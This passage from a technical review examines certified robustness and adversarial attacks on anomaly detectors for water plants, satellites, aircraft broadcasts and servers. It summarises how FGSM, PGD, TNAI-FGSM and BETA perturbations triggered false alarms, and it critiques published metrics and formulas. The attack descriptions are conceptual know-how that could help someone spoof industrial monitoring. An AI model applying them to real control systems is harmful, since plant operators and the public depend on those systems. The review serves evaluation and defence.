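One can only estimate q from a sample, so the guarantee is probabilistic. If 841 of 1,000 copies score below the threshold, one can be 99.9% confident only that q is above about 80.5%, which reduces the radius to 0.43. Even if all 1,000 copies score below it, the lower bound on q is only 99.3%, so the radius can't exceed 1.23.

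The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, and the original may be much easier to trigger. Suppose the original raises an alarm only in a band of values 0.01 wide, starting 0.05 from a healthy reading. With σ = 0.5, fewer than 1% of the noisy copies land in the band, so the smoothed detector raises no alarm. The smoothed radius is about 1.2 with unlimited samples, but a change of 0.05 still sets off the original. An operator who wants the guarantee must run the smoothed detector, which takes 86.4 million network evaluations a day at 1,000 copies per window and one window per second.

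### Turning the L2 radius into a DTW radius

A delayed signal can be close to the original in DTW distance and far from it in L2, so an L2 radius can't be used directly as a DTW radius. To convert it, Liu and colleagues allow DTW to match only readings at most w steps apart. The highest and lowest original readings within w steps of each time step form an envelope around the window. An altered reading inside the envelope may add nothing to the DTW distance, but if it lies outside, the excess must count towards the distance. Adding up the excesses as in an L2 norm gives a lower bound on the DTW distance, called the Keogh lower bound.

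Let Δᵢ be the distance from reading i to the farther edge of the envelope, and let R be the L2 length of all these distances together. A change of length R can stay entirely inside the envelope, so the DTW certificate is zero whenever r ≤ R. For larger r, Liu and colleagues give the DTW radius as

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

where M is the largest Δᵢ. This formula appears to be too generous. It assumes that the cheapest way to exceed an L2 length of r puts all the excess on the reading with the most room. Spreading the excess over all the readings, in proportion to their room, costs less. The argument then proves only e = r − R.

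For example, suppose one sensor rises by 0.025 per step over a window of 50 steps, and w is 4. Every Δᵢ is 0.1, so R is 0.71. If r is 1.0, the published formula gives a DTW radius of 0.61, and the corrected formula gives 0.29. Shifting the rise four steps earlier and adding 0.042 to every reading makes a change with an L2 length just above 1.0, so the smoothing guarantee doesn't cover it. But its DTW distance is about 0.42, which is inside the published formula's radius of 0.61.

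The guarantee has one case for windows that raise an alarm and another for windows that don't. Liu and colleagues call a false alarm caused by altering healthy data an "availability attack". The error in the formula affects both cases, but it doesn't affect the original L2 guarantee, which also covers both kinds of window.

### Certified radii and detection accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets, including spacecraft telemetry (SMAP and MSL) and server measurements (SMD). COUTA and DeepSVDDTS learn a region that contains the normal data, and TimesNet models patterns within and across a signal's cycles. Each window had 50 steps, and the tests used w = 4, σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies. The table gives the mean DTW radius for each detector on each dataset, with the change in F1 score after smoothing in brackets.

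| Dataset (number of channels) | COUTA | TimesNet | DeepSVDDTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMAP (25) | 0.037 (+0.17) | 0.039 (+0.13) | 0.052 (+0.03) |
| SMD (25) | 0.083 (−0.05) | 0.032 (−0.07) | 0.255 (+0.01) |
| MSL (55) | 0.057 (−0.21) | 0.056 (+0.17) | 0.123 (−0.01) |
| NIPS-TS-SWAN (38) | 0.022 (−0.04) | 0.013 (0.00) | 0.227 (0.00) |
| NIPS-TS-CREDITCARD (29) | 0.232 (−0.19) | 0.028 (+0.03) | 0.105 (−0.01) |
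| NIPS-TS-WATER (9) | 0.070 (+0.08) | 0.120 (−0.23) | 0.189 (0.00) |
| UCR-1 (1) | 0.177 (+0.28) | 0.011 (−0.04) | 0.351 (+0.17) |
| UCR-2 (1) | 0.022 (−0.04) | 0.036 (0.00) | 0.033 (+0.19) |

Smoothing raised the F1 score in 13 of the 24 combinations and lowered it in 11, with a median change close to zero. Liu and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, which is fair for the typical case, but the score fell sharply in three combinations. It dropped from 0.778 to 0.550 for TimesNet on NIPS-TS-WATER, from 0.911 to 0.706 for COUTA on MSL, and from 0.192 to 0.003 for COUTA on NIPS-TS-CREDITCARD.

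The credit-card result also shows why certified radii should be reported with a measure of accuracy. The smoothed COUTA had a non-zero radius for 99.86% of inputs, the highest share in the study, but its AUROC had fallen from 0.900 to 0.300, worse than guessing. The lowest share across all the combinations was 10.56%. These shares and the mean radii combine healthy and anomalous inputs, so they don't give the typical radius for a healthy window. The F1 scores don't measure how often the smoothed detectors raise false alarms.

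The formula is one reason to be cautious about the reported radii. Another is that some are larger than should be possible. A DTW radius can't exceed the L2 radius it is derived from, which is at most 1.23 with these settings, but the largest radii reported for DeepSVDDTS on SMD, MSL and NIPS-TS-SWAN are all above 2.2.

Even taken at face value, most of the radii are small. On MSL, COUTA's mean radius of 0.057 would allow all 2,750 readings in a window to shift by only about 0.001 each. Shifting one flat signal by 0.1 for 50 steps is a change of size 0.71, twice the largest mean radius in the table.

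More noise gives larger radii, but too much makes the detector perform poorly. For COUTA on SMD, raising σ from 1.0 to 2.0 increased the mean radius from 0.121 to 0.456 but cut the F1 score from 0.673 to 0.315. Longer windows made certification harder. On the same data with σ at 0.5, the share of inputs with a non-zero radius fell from 92.59% for 10-step windows to 41.05% for 200-step windows.

### Checking every input in a set

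Formal verification takes a network and a set of inputs, and either proves that every input in the set gives the required output or finds one that doesn't. The pump is again small enough to work through. A network can compute the gap between flow and pressure with two ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero:

|flow − pressure| = ReLU(flow − pressure) + ReLU(pressure − flow)

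The alarm sounds when the gap reaches 1.0, and the L∞ crossing distance from (1.0, 0.6) is 0.3. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that no change of up to 0.29 per reading can cause an alarm. Changes of this size keep flow minus pressure between −0.18 and 0.98, so the first unit's output is at most 0.98 and the second's is at most 0.18. These limits add up to 1.16, which is above the alarm level, so the check is inconclusive.

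But the two units can't both be positive at once. If flow is higher, the gap is at most 0.98, and if pressure is higher, it is at most 0.18. Treating the cases separately proves that no alarm is possible. The quicker method, which bounds each unit on its own, works only for budgets below 0.25.

A complete verifier covers all such cases, so bisecting over the budget can bring the proved distance as close as desired to the true one. However, the number of cases can double with each added ReLU unit, so ten units have up to 1,024 combinations of on and off. Solvers rule out many combinations early, but Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. Faster verifiers use looser bounds, like the 1.16 above, and sometimes return no answer.

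### Verifying a fault classifier for satellites

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) applies the complete verifier Marabou to a system that monitors reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. The system uses time series of spin rate and friction torque to recognise four confidential anomalies, A to D, each at three levels of urgency. It first converts each series into histograms of the changes in friction. Two small networks, each with one hidden layer of ten ReLU units, then detect anomalies C and D.

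These classifiers were trained on labelled faults and have no adjustable alarm threshold. The closest equivalent to a false alarm is a flip from "no C" to C, or from "no D" to D. The study tested 300 correctly classified "no C" series and 300 correctly classified "no D" series, but a series without one anomaly can still contain another. Only 50 of the "no C" series came from nominal operation, and the rest had anomaly A or D. Of the "no D" series, 100 were nominal.

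Marabou can't analyse the Python code that produces the histograms, so Longuet and colleagues altered each series ten times, computed the ten histograms, and recorded the lowest and highest value in each bin. Marabou then checked every histogram between these limits. For one series with anomaly C at its lowest urgency, adding noise of 0.5% of the signal's amplitude gave limits between which Marabou found a histogram that the network assigned to the middle urgency.

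The study measured the share of series proved stable at increasing strengths of six perturbations. It stopped where no series remained stable, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels for amplitude scaling and 35 for the others, apart from missing data, which has no such ratio. At 35 decibels, the typical change is about 1.8% of the typical signal value. The results differed by perturbation:

| Perturbation | Stability of the exact class | Stability of anomaly present or absent |
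| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform noise | much better than for the other noises | again the best of the three noises |
| Gaussian noise | worse than for uniform noise | more missed anomalies at high strength |
| Poisson noise | worst of the three noises | up to 100% of anomalies at risk of a miss at high strength |
| Linear trend | little change | fairly stable |
| Missing data (0.1% to 50%) | little change for most classes | fairly stable |
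| Amplitude scaling | poor above 2% | fairly stable, with misses likelier than false alarms |

The last column ignores changes between urgency levels. Ignoring them can improve the results only for anomalous series, because a change from "no C" to any level of C already counted as a false alarm.

The proofs apply to ranges of histograms, which Longuet and colleagues acknowledge can leave out some histograms that the perturbations could produce and include others that they could not. They found that the range changed little after ten perturbed copies and consider it a good approximation. Still, for random noise, an eleventh copy has up to a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range in any given bin. A series counted as stable could therefore change classification under the same noise, and a counterexample may be a histogram that no altered series would produce.

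Longuet and colleagues also found a set of simple conditions that guarantee a "no C" answer, based on the limits of each bin, a weighted sum of the bins between 0.51 and 1, and averages over three and four neighbouring bins. They used Marabou to prove, without relying on sampled perturbations, that the network never reports anomaly C for a histogram that meets all the conditions. Only four of the "no C" histograms, or 1.3%, fell outside the weighted-sum limits. An engineer can check a new histogram against these conditions directly, whatever caused the change. The team found no such conditions for anomaly D.

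### Changes outside the proved set

Every guarantee here depends on a set of changes chosen beforehand. The satellite study applied its six perturbations one at a time, so its results don't cover a sensor that drifts and becomes noisier at the same time. With w = 4, the DTW guarantee is much weaker for a delay of five steps than for a delay of four. A change in operating point may move many sensors much further than any certified radius.

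A guarantee for one window doesn't automatically cover a continuous record. A single altered reading can affect a dozen overlapping windows, and each needs its own certificate. With smoothing, each certificate has its own chance of error. At 99.9% confidence and one window per second, up to about 86 certificates a day could be wrong on average, although a wrong certificate doesn't necessarily lead to a false alarm.

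Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves that an answer is stable but doesn't prove that it is correct. If a detector provably raises no alarm for any change smaller than 0.038, it will also miss every real fault that alters the window by less than that.

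## How little did it take to trigger false alarms in published experiments?

Four studies published between 2021 and 2025 attacked trained detectors for water plants, spacecraft, servers, aircraft tracks and air-quality sensors. Each set a limit in advance on how much a window could be changed, and none searched for the smallest change that would trigger an alarm. A false alarm in these studies therefore shows only that the smallest change needed is no larger than the limit. Most of the studies report accuracy or F1 instead of a false-alarm rate, so readers have to work out how many healthy windows triggered false alarms.

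### Two water testbeds

Jia and colleagues attacked forecasting detectors for two testbeds in Singapore, the SWaT water-treatment plant and the WADI water-distribution network. They had white-box access and took a single signed gradient step of fixed size. Their test recordings mix normal operation with staged attacks. They altered the normal records to raise the forecast error and the attack records to lower it, and reported the results for both together.

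Three of their figures are enough to separate out the false alarms. Precision P is the share of alarms that are correct, recall R is the share of attack records that the detector flags, and accuracy is the share of all records it gets right. If a share π of the records belong to attacks, then, as shares of all records,

false alarms = πR(1 − P)/P

misses = π(1 − R)

Together these must equal 1 minus the accuracy, which gives π. Dividing the false alarms by 1 − π then gives the share of normal records flagged. On unaltered SWaT data, precision was 0.96, recall 0.86 and accuracy 89.4%, so π is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is about 5%. The same calculation for the other results gives:

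| Change | Normal records flagged, SWaT | Normal records flagged, WADI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 28% |
| Every sensor by 1% | 49% | 55% |
| Every sensor by 10% | 73% | 61% |
| Sensors by 1%, plus valves and pumps | 46% | about 100% |
| Sensors by 10%, plus valves and pumps | 78% | about 100% |

A 1% change to the sensor readings was enough to make the detectors flag about half of the normal records. The running total in these detectors probably explains much of this. Its allowance is only 0.05 standard deviations, and Jia and colleagues altered the whole recording, so small errors had a long time to add up. The same 1% change confined to one 12-second window might have had very little effect.

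The rates in the table are rough. The implied share of attack records on SWaT falls from 60% without noise to 11% in the last row, although both rows start from the same recordings. Jia and colleagues relabelled the altered data by whether the readings stayed within acceptable operating ranges, so noise could change which records counted as normal. That could explain a rise in the share, but a fall this large is hard to explain.

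The meaning of 1% is also unclear. The text describes a percentage of the original value, while the formula adds 0.01 to readings scaled between 0 and 1. If a tank's level can range from 0 to 1,000 mm and is now at 100 mm, the change would be 1 mm according to the text and 10 mm according to the formula.

Changing the valves and pumps can expose an attack, because the fixed rules in SWaT's controllers caught 88% of the altered data in the test that changed everything. Jia and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate solutions, to find valve and pump settings that passed the rules. With those settings, the detector still flagged about 66% of normal records, by the calculation above. Changes to the sensors alone rarely broke a rule, so the 1% sensor test is the more worrying result for an operator.

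### A satellite monitor in use

Tariq and colleagues tested three detectors, with a fixed limit of 0.1 standard deviations on the change to each reading. They used FGSM and a 40-step version of PGD, first with white-box access and then through simpler surrogate models. The PGD step was also 0.1, as large as the limit, so the search was coarse and smaller steps might have found more effective changes.

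One of the detectors, CLMPPCA, was monitoring the South Korean satellite KOMPSAT-5 at the time. It forecasts telemetry and compares the forecast error with a threshold based on a moving average. Tariq and colleagues trained it separately on ten of the satellite's subsystems. The table gives the forecast error under PGD, with the increase over the unaltered data in brackets.

| Subsystem | No attack | White-box | Surrogate |
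| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.688 (28×) | 0.333 (13×) |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.748 (37×) | 0.382 (19×) |
| 3 | 0.646 | 11.20 (17×) | 5.216 (8×) |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.205 (11×) | 0.135 (8×) |
| 5 | 0.078 | 2.459 (32×) | 1.301 (17×) |
| 6 | 0.081 | 3.391 (42×) | 1.630 (20×) |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.430 (15×) | 0.206 (7×) |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.231 (15×) | 0.139 (9×) |
| 9 | 0.043 | 1.798 (42×) | 1.105 (26×) |
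| 10 | 0.106 | 0.555 (5×) | 0.249 (2×) |

The paper's text describes the increase as up to twentyfold, but its figures range from about 5 to 42 times. The surrogate attacks produced 45% to 66% of the white-box error. They needed no access to CLMPPCA's gradients, but they assumed that the attacker could obtain suitable training data for the surrogate.

Only 1% of this dataset is anomalous, so these averages mostly describe healthy telemetry. They don't give the number of false alarms, which depends on the threshold. A fivefold increase might leave the error well below the threshold in one subsystem and push it far above the threshold in another. Tariq and colleagues say the error was always above the threshold under both attacks, which would mean that every healthy window crossed it.

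They also report that CLMPPCA's developers reproduced the attacks on the deployed system, which was then offline while the developers looked for defences. Tariq and Woo had helped to develop CLMPPCA, so this was not an independent replication.

### Did every window raise an alarm?

The second detector, MSCRED, reconstructs its input. Tariq and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with 30 channels and say that under both white-box attacks it classified all the normal data as anomalous. Consistent with this, they describe a plot in which the anomaly scores stay above the threshold throughout. But after FGSM they report a precision of 0.487, a recall of 0.500 and an F1 score of 0.493, which a detector that flags everything could not produce.

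The paper gives the share of anomalies in this dataset as 1.1%. If the detector flags everything, it catches every anomaly, so its recall is 1, but only 1.1% of its alarms are correct. Some software reports a macro-average instead, which computes each metric once with anomalies as the target class and once with normal data as the target class, then takes the mean. Neither method comes close to the published numbers:

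| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published result after FGSM | 0.487 | 0.500 | 0.493 |
| Everything flagged, anomalies as target | 0.011 | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| Everything flagged, macro-average | 0.006 | 0.500 | 0.011 |
| Nothing flagged, macro-average | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.497 |

The published result looks most like that of a detector that raised no alarms. The match would be exact if 97.4% of the windows were normal, because the macro-averaged precision would then be 0.974/2, or 0.487. Counting windows instead of time steps might explain why this percentage differs from 98.9%. However, the precision after PGD was 0.485, which would require 97.0% of the windows to be normal, and the choice of attack can't change that percentage.

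If the figures are not macro-averages, MSCRED caught half the anomalies and slightly over half of its alarms were false. But because anomalies are so rare in this data, it would have flagged only about 0.6% of the normal data.

The satellite results have the same problem. Tariq and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.50 for all ten subsystems. With 1% anomalies, a detector that never raised an alarm would have a macro-averaged F1 of 0.497, and one that flagged everything would score about 0.01.

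The plots are probably right and the metrics wrong, since both attacks increase the detector's error, which should cause alarms, and the forecast errors in the satellite table did increase sharply. Still, the text implies that every healthy window had an L∞ crossing distance of at most 0.1, while the metrics, if correct, confirm this for almost none of them. To settle the question, a replication would only need to publish the number of normal windows flagged before and after the attack.

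According to the paper's appendix, L2 versions of FGSM and PGD had almost no effect on MSCRED's scores. Tariq and colleagues suggest that such attacks are harder to optimise. A simpler reason may be that the L2 attacks were allowed much smaller changes. Moving 300 readings by 0.1 each gives an L2 length of 1.73, which is far over the limit if they kept it at 0.1.

### Why F1 hides the direction of the change

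The third detector, MTAD-GAT, combines forecasting with reconstruction and learns which sensors are related. Tariq and colleagues tested it on data from a Mars rover (MSL), an Earth-observation satellite (SMAP) and computer servers (SMD).

| Data | F1, no attack | F1, white-box PGD | F1, PGD through a surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSL | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| SMAP | 0.894 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
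| SMD | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

For the rover, the main text attributes the drop to a large number of false alarms. The appendix attributes it to missed anomalies and says that the detector raised fewer alarms under attack. The F1 score can't settle which is right, because it treats the two kinds of error identically:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + misses)

An F1 of 0.687 after the attack could result from either false alarms or missed anomalies. About 10% of the rover data is anomalous, so if precision and recall were both 0.95 before the attack, the detector flagged about 0.6% of normal data. If the attack caused only false alarms, precision fell to 0.54 and the false-alarm rate rose to about 9%. If it only hid anomalies, recall fell to 0.54 and the false-alarm rate dropped to 0.3%.

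On the server data, the appendix does attribute the drop to false alarms. Only about 4% of that data is anomalous, so even a small number of false alarms lowers F1 sharply. If recall stayed at 0.999, the white-box attack flagged about 4.4% of normal data and the surrogate attack about 2.9%. Those rates would still overwhelm an operator who had planned for 0.1%, but they fall far short of every window crossing the threshold.

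### Aircraft position broadcasts

Aircraft broadcast their position, altitude, speed and heading in radio messages that are neither encrypted nor authenticated. Luo, Wang and colleagues attacked four detectors meant to spot false messages, and reported false alarms and misses separately (*Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models*, 2024).

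Two of the detectors forecast the next message, one with an LSTM and one with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler network of the same kind. The other two reconstruct the messages, one with an LSTM autoencoder and one with a variational autoencoder, which encodes its input as a probability distribution. The alarm threshold for each detector comes from a sphere fitted around its errors on the training data. Luo and colleagues trained the detectors on 50 real flights and tested them on 40 others, with simulated anomalies in the second half of each flight.

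The attacks were white-box and could change each reading by at most 0.05. Luo and colleagues tested FGSM, the basic iterative method, and their own attack, TNAI-FGSM. TNAI-FGSM averages each message's gradient with those of the six messages before and after it, and adds up the gradients from all earlier steps before taking the sign. The table gives the average share of normal messages flagged.

| Detector | No attack | FGSM | Basic iterative method | TNAI-FGSM |
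| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM forecaster | 9% | 52% | 85% | 94% |
| GRU forecaster | 9% | 50% | 83% | 93% |
| LSTM autoencoder | 8% | 36% | 67% | 91% |
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 26% | 61% | 91% |

Misses fell at the same time. The LSTM forecaster missed 10.7% of anomalous messages without the attack and 2.7% under TNAI-FGSM, because the attack raised the errors on both normal and anomalous messages.

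The differences between columns show why a failed attack is weak evidence of where the boundary lies. At the same budget, the basic iterative method left 39% of normal messages unflagged by the variational autoencoder, while TNAI-FGSM left only 9%. At least 30% of the normal messages therefore had a crossing within the budget that the weaker attack missed. Luo and colleagues attribute the improvement to TNAI-FGSM's use of neighbouring messages and its steadier search direction.

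Luo and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the budget. With TNAI-FGSM, the variational autoencoder's accuracy stopped falling noticeably at about 0.05, compared with 0.07 for the basic iterative method and 0.08 for FGSM. Of the results in the four studies, these curves come closest to showing how crossing distances are distributed, but they combine false alarms with misses and don't follow individual messages.

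The paper describes the changes as imperceptible, but this is hard to judge because it does not give the units of the budget. If the readings were scaled between 0 and 1 and altitude ran from 0 to 12,000 metres, a budget of 0.05 would be 600 metres, about twice the usual vertical separation between airliners.

Changes computed on the LSTM forecaster also worked on the other three detectors, at a slightly larger budget of 0.07. TNAI-FGSM lowered their accuracy by 28.5% to 36.9%, and FGSM by 14.2% to 18.6%. Half of the test messages were normal, so if the drops are in percentage points and the number of missed anomalies stayed constant, the smallest TNAI-FGSM drop, 28.5% for the variational autoencoder, means the attack added about 57 false alarms per 100 normal messages.

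F1 is misleading here too, because Luo and colleagues treat normal messages as the target class. Their aircraft detector, a variational autoencoder, has an F1 score of 13.6% under TNAI-FGSM. With anomalies as the target class, as is usual, the same average error rates would give about 68%. The choice of target class therefore accounts for nearly all of the fivefold gap between the detector's 13.6% and MTAD-GAT's 68.7%.

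### Changing only a few other sensors

An attacker may be unable to alter every reading. In *Budgeted Adversarial Attack against Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025) tested BETA, an attack that tries to change whether the detector flags one protected sensor by altering one to six others.

The two detectors, GDN and TopoGDN, are graph neural networks that learn which sensors are related and forecast each sensor from its own past readings and those of its neighbours. Changing the neighbours' readings can therefore make the forecast for a target sensor wrong without changing that sensor's own reading. In BETA, the attacker knows the graph and can query the detector, but must train a surrogate to obtain gradients. An explanation method then identifies the sensors that most influence the target, and PGD changes their readings by up to 0.1 on a scale from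 0 to 1.

The threshold is set high, at the largest normalised error on the validation data, so no validation window exceeds it before the attack. For GDN on SWaT, it is 26 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the errors) above the median.

Xaviar and Ardakanian report how often the decision about the target sensor was correct. These are the results for changes to five sensors:

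| Data (number of sensors) | GDN: none / random / BETA | TopoGDN: none / random / BETA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air quality in Fresno (41) | 85.7% / 74.9% / 30.3% | 87.5% / 78.8% / 45.5% |
| SWaT (51) | 83.6% / 72.6% / 43.3% | 89.3% / 79.9% / 64.2% |
| WADI (127) | 90.2% / 88.2% / 68.4% | 98.5% / 96.5% / 73.9% |

The random attack replaced the readings of five randomly chosen sensors with values from anywhere in their range. It could make much larger changes than BETA but still did less damage. With BETA, altering a single sensor was enough to reduce GDN's accuracy on the air-quality data from 85.7% to 49.8%.

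BETA can be used either to trigger a false alarm or to hide an anomaly, and the published metrics combine the two. The paper illustrates both with one example from SWaT but gives no rate for either. Small changes to a flow sensor and a chemical analyser made the detector report anomalies in an unaltered tank-level sensor. The same example shows real anomalies in the tank level going undetected.

Without knowing how the paper counts decisions, one can't tell how many of GDN's errors on the air-quality data under BETA were false alarms and how many were misses. The paper's accuracy and F1 scores are evidently calculated over different decisions. Before the attack, GDN's F1 on this data was 0.979, which allows at most about 1% of decisions to be wrong, while its accuracy for the target sensor implies 14%. If both scores covered the same decisions, one could work out a minimum false-alarm rate.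 A quarter of the test data is anomalous, and about 70% of GDN's decisions under BETA were wrong, so even if it missed every anomaly, the remaining 45 percentage points would be false alarms, or 60% of all normal decisions.

How much careful sensor selection seems to matter also depends on the metric. On the air-quality data, the random attack reduced GDN's F1 score from 0.979 to 0.365, almost as low as the 0.279 it reached under BETA.

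Two smaller inconsistencies are reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. For the same detector, data and number of sensors, the paper reports an accuracy of 30.3% in one table and 26.3% in another. The update formula, as printed, would also set every unselected sensor to zero, including the protected one. This is probably a notation error. Under that formula, altering more sensors would leave fewer at zero, yet the damage grew with every sensor added.

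### Random corruption

*Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* tested ten detectors on five datasets, using changes that were not tailored to any detector. Some tests added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. Others set 10%, 25% or 50% of the channels to zero, or shifted the whole test record by two, five or ten time steps.

If the data are in standardised units, the middle noise level has about the same L2 length as Tariq and colleagues' budget of 0.1 on every reading. The results still can't be compared, because the benchmark's robustness test measures how well each detector ranks anomalies above normal data, while Tariq and colleagues report F1 scores at an alarm threshold.

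A ranking score can't measure false alarms. Suppose healthy windows score between 0.1 and 0.3, anomalies score between 0.8 and 1.2, and the threshold is 0.5. If noise adds 0.4 to every score, all the healthy windows reach the threshold, but the anomalies still rank above them, so the ranking score stays perfect.

The time shift is even less informative about false alarms. When the entire record moves by five steps, the detector processes almost exactly the same windows, slightly earlier or later. The shift instead changes how well its scores line up with the labels.

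### Which figures can be compared

The safest comparisons are between attacks on the same detector with the same data and budget. These include the three attacks on each aircraft detector and the white-box and surrogate attacks on each satellite subsystem. Comparisons between detectors are weaker, even within one study. Before any attack, the LSTM forecaster for aircraft flagged 9% of normal messages and the variational autoencoder flagged 5%, so some of the difference between them under FGSM may come from how their thresholds were set.

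Between studies, the budgets need converting first. A sensor that spends equal time at every level has a range of about 3.5 standard deviations, while long records of a bell-shaped reading can span eight. On that basis:

| Study | Budget per reading | Rough size in standard deviations | Readings that may change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and colleagues, 1% | 0.01 of the scaled range | 0.035 to 0.08 | all sensors |
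| Jia and colleagues, 10% | 0.1 of the scaled range | 0.35 to 0.8 | all sensors |
| Tariq and colleagues | 0.1 standard deviations | 0.1 | all |
| Luo and colleagues | 0.05, units not given | unknown | all |
| Xaviar and Ardakanian | 0.1 of the scaled range | 0.35 to 0.8 | one to six sensors |

BETA's budget is the same number as Tariq and colleagues', but it lets each altered reading move about four to eight times as far. Jia and colleagues' smaller budget is the tightest of those that can be converted.

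The starting thresholds differ just as much. WADI's detector already flagged 28% of normal records, so many of the others were probably close to an alarm. The graph-based detectors started with a threshold above every validation error. An attack that fails against a threshold set that way might easily succeed against one like WADI's.

The false-alarm rates from the aircraft study are the most dependable of the four because Luo and colleagues counted them directly. For every detector, more than 90% of normal messages had a crossing distance of at most 0.05, in whatever units the paper used. For the water testbeds, the derived rates suggest that about half of the normal records crossed the alarm threshold with changes of at most 1%, if the changes could continue throughout the recording. The F1 scores don't show what share of normal records crossed for a given size of change, and none of the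 experiments shows how much smaller the changes could have been.

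## When is the alarm a mistake, and when is it correct?

Attack studies generally count an alarm on altered healthy data as a false alarm. The equivalent assumption is easy to defend for image classifiers, since a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel changes slightly. But an anomaly detector is meant to report data that differ from normal operation. An altered window does differ, so the alarm may be correct.

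A detector that ignored all small changes could miss real faults. In rotating machinery, for example, the vibrations of different parts should stay synchronized. *Pi-transformer* (2025) notes that a slight change in their timing can be a sign of mechanical failure, even when every vibration stays within its normal limits.

An operator should be able to learn something about the plant or its instruments from an alarm. The operator learns nothing about either if sensor noise or ordinary variation could have produced the change that set it off. The alarm also misleads an operator who wants to know about the plant if the readings changed but the plant did not.

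### What noise can explain

A change may matter even if it moves no reading by more than its usual noise, because noise pushes different readings in unrelated directions, while a crossing perturbation pushes them all towards the alarm boundary. Suppose each of the 612 readings in a water-plant window has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the whole window also has a standard deviation of only 1 along any single direction, because most of the individual pushes cancel out.

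Moving every reading by 0.1 makes a change with an L2 length of 2.47. Noise alone moves a window that far in the same direction about 0.7% of the time. With a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, a detector shouldn't flag a change that noise produces seven times as often, so an alarm here would be a mistake. Moving every reading by 0.5 makes a change of length 12.4. Each reading has still moved by only half its usual noise, but noise would not produce a change of this length in the lifetime of the plant, so an alarm may be unwelcome but isn't a reaction to noise.

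Whether the plant has changed also depends on whether anything acts on the readings. If a level sensor starts to read 10 mm too high, the water level stays the same at first, but a controller that relies on the sensor will soon let out 10 mm of water.

### Three kinds of change

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should respond to a calibration offset or a slow drift in a sensor. Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations*, tested 14 detectors on seven industrial and server datasets after adding drift, noise and sensor dropouts. They call these changes "misleading sensor perturbations" and want detectors to withstand them. Under a logarithmic drift, the F1 score of a detector that estimates how probable each reading is collapsed on data from a water-circulation testbed and nuclear turbogenerators, but fell only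 from 0.795 to 0.783 on SWaT. In Blakely's study, slow sensor drift represents an attack that a good detector should flag, so the same alarm could count as correct there and as a mistake in the benchmark.

The disagreement disappears if the alarm specifies what is wrong. In *Self-verifying time-resolved multicomponent gas analysis from raw sensor signals* (Zhou, Minami and Yoshikawa, 2026), a neural network takes signals from twelve gas sensors exposed to water and ethanol vapour, estimates the concentration of each gas and reconstructs the signals. When the researchers added an offset of up to one standard deviation to one sensor, the estimated concentrations changed only modestly, but the mismatch between that sensor's measured and reconstructed signals grew steadily with the offset. An alarm here would be correct if it reported a sensor fault but wrong if it reported a change in the gas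 mixture, and a detector that produces a single score can't distinguish the two.

The alarm is more often right when it responds to a **broken correlation**, such as a gap between two sensors that normally agree. If the agreement has a physical cause, something in the plant or in a sensor must have changed.

*Graph Foundation Models Can Become Effective Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detectors* (2026) provides some evidence, from one computer server, that relations between sensors can help distinguish real anomalies from harmless spikes. The two had similar scores when the detector considered the readings directly, but the real anomalies disturbed the relations much more. Taking those relations into account cut false alarms from 918 to 599, and the paper reports no loss of real detections.

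Some correlations also come from habit and have no physical cause. If operators have always run two pumps together, their flows will be almost perfectly correlated in the training data. The first time an operator runs one pump alone, the correlation breaks and the detector raises a false alarm.

The third kind of change is a **pattern that no physical process could produce**, such as the sawtooth that signed gradient steps can leave in a tank-level signal. The objection is strongest here, because readings that the plant can't have produced are wrong and an operator should know about them.

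Recording faults can produce impossible signals without any attacker. Zhou and colleagues cut a segment out of a gas recording and joined the ends, as might happen when a data logger restarts. The reconstructed signals still matched the measured ones, because every value was normal. But the network's outputs no longer fit the equations for how the sensor coatings absorb gas, and the equation errors spiked at the join. Replacing 20 seconds of a recording with the same 20 seconds from another raised the signal mismatch by less than 7% on average, but the equation errors spiked at both joins.

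An impossible signal that sets off an alarm is therefore poor evidence that the detector is too sensitive, but an attacker could still use it to flood the control room with alarms.

### How to judge an altered signal

The simplest check is whether every reading stays within its operating limits. Jia and colleagues used this check to relabel their altered water-plant records. But many faults and attacks leave every reading within its limits. Blakely tested an alarm that sounds only when a sensor leaves its permitted range. It never raised a false alarm, but across eight kinds of disturbance its median detection rate was zero at the three milder severity levels and 10.9% at the most severe. It also doesn't cover valves, pumps and other actuators, because the limits exist only for sensors.

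Physical relations between channels rule out more changes. Blakely's slide presentation *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (April 2026) describes a program that checks ten constraints on the sodium facility's cold trap, which cools liquid sodium to remove impurities. Temperatures must lie between 100 and 300 °C and differ by less than 5 °C across sensors. Other constraints cover the energy balance, the relation between flow and temperature, and how fast each sensor's reading may change. The program also distinguishes idling, starting up, running and shutting down.

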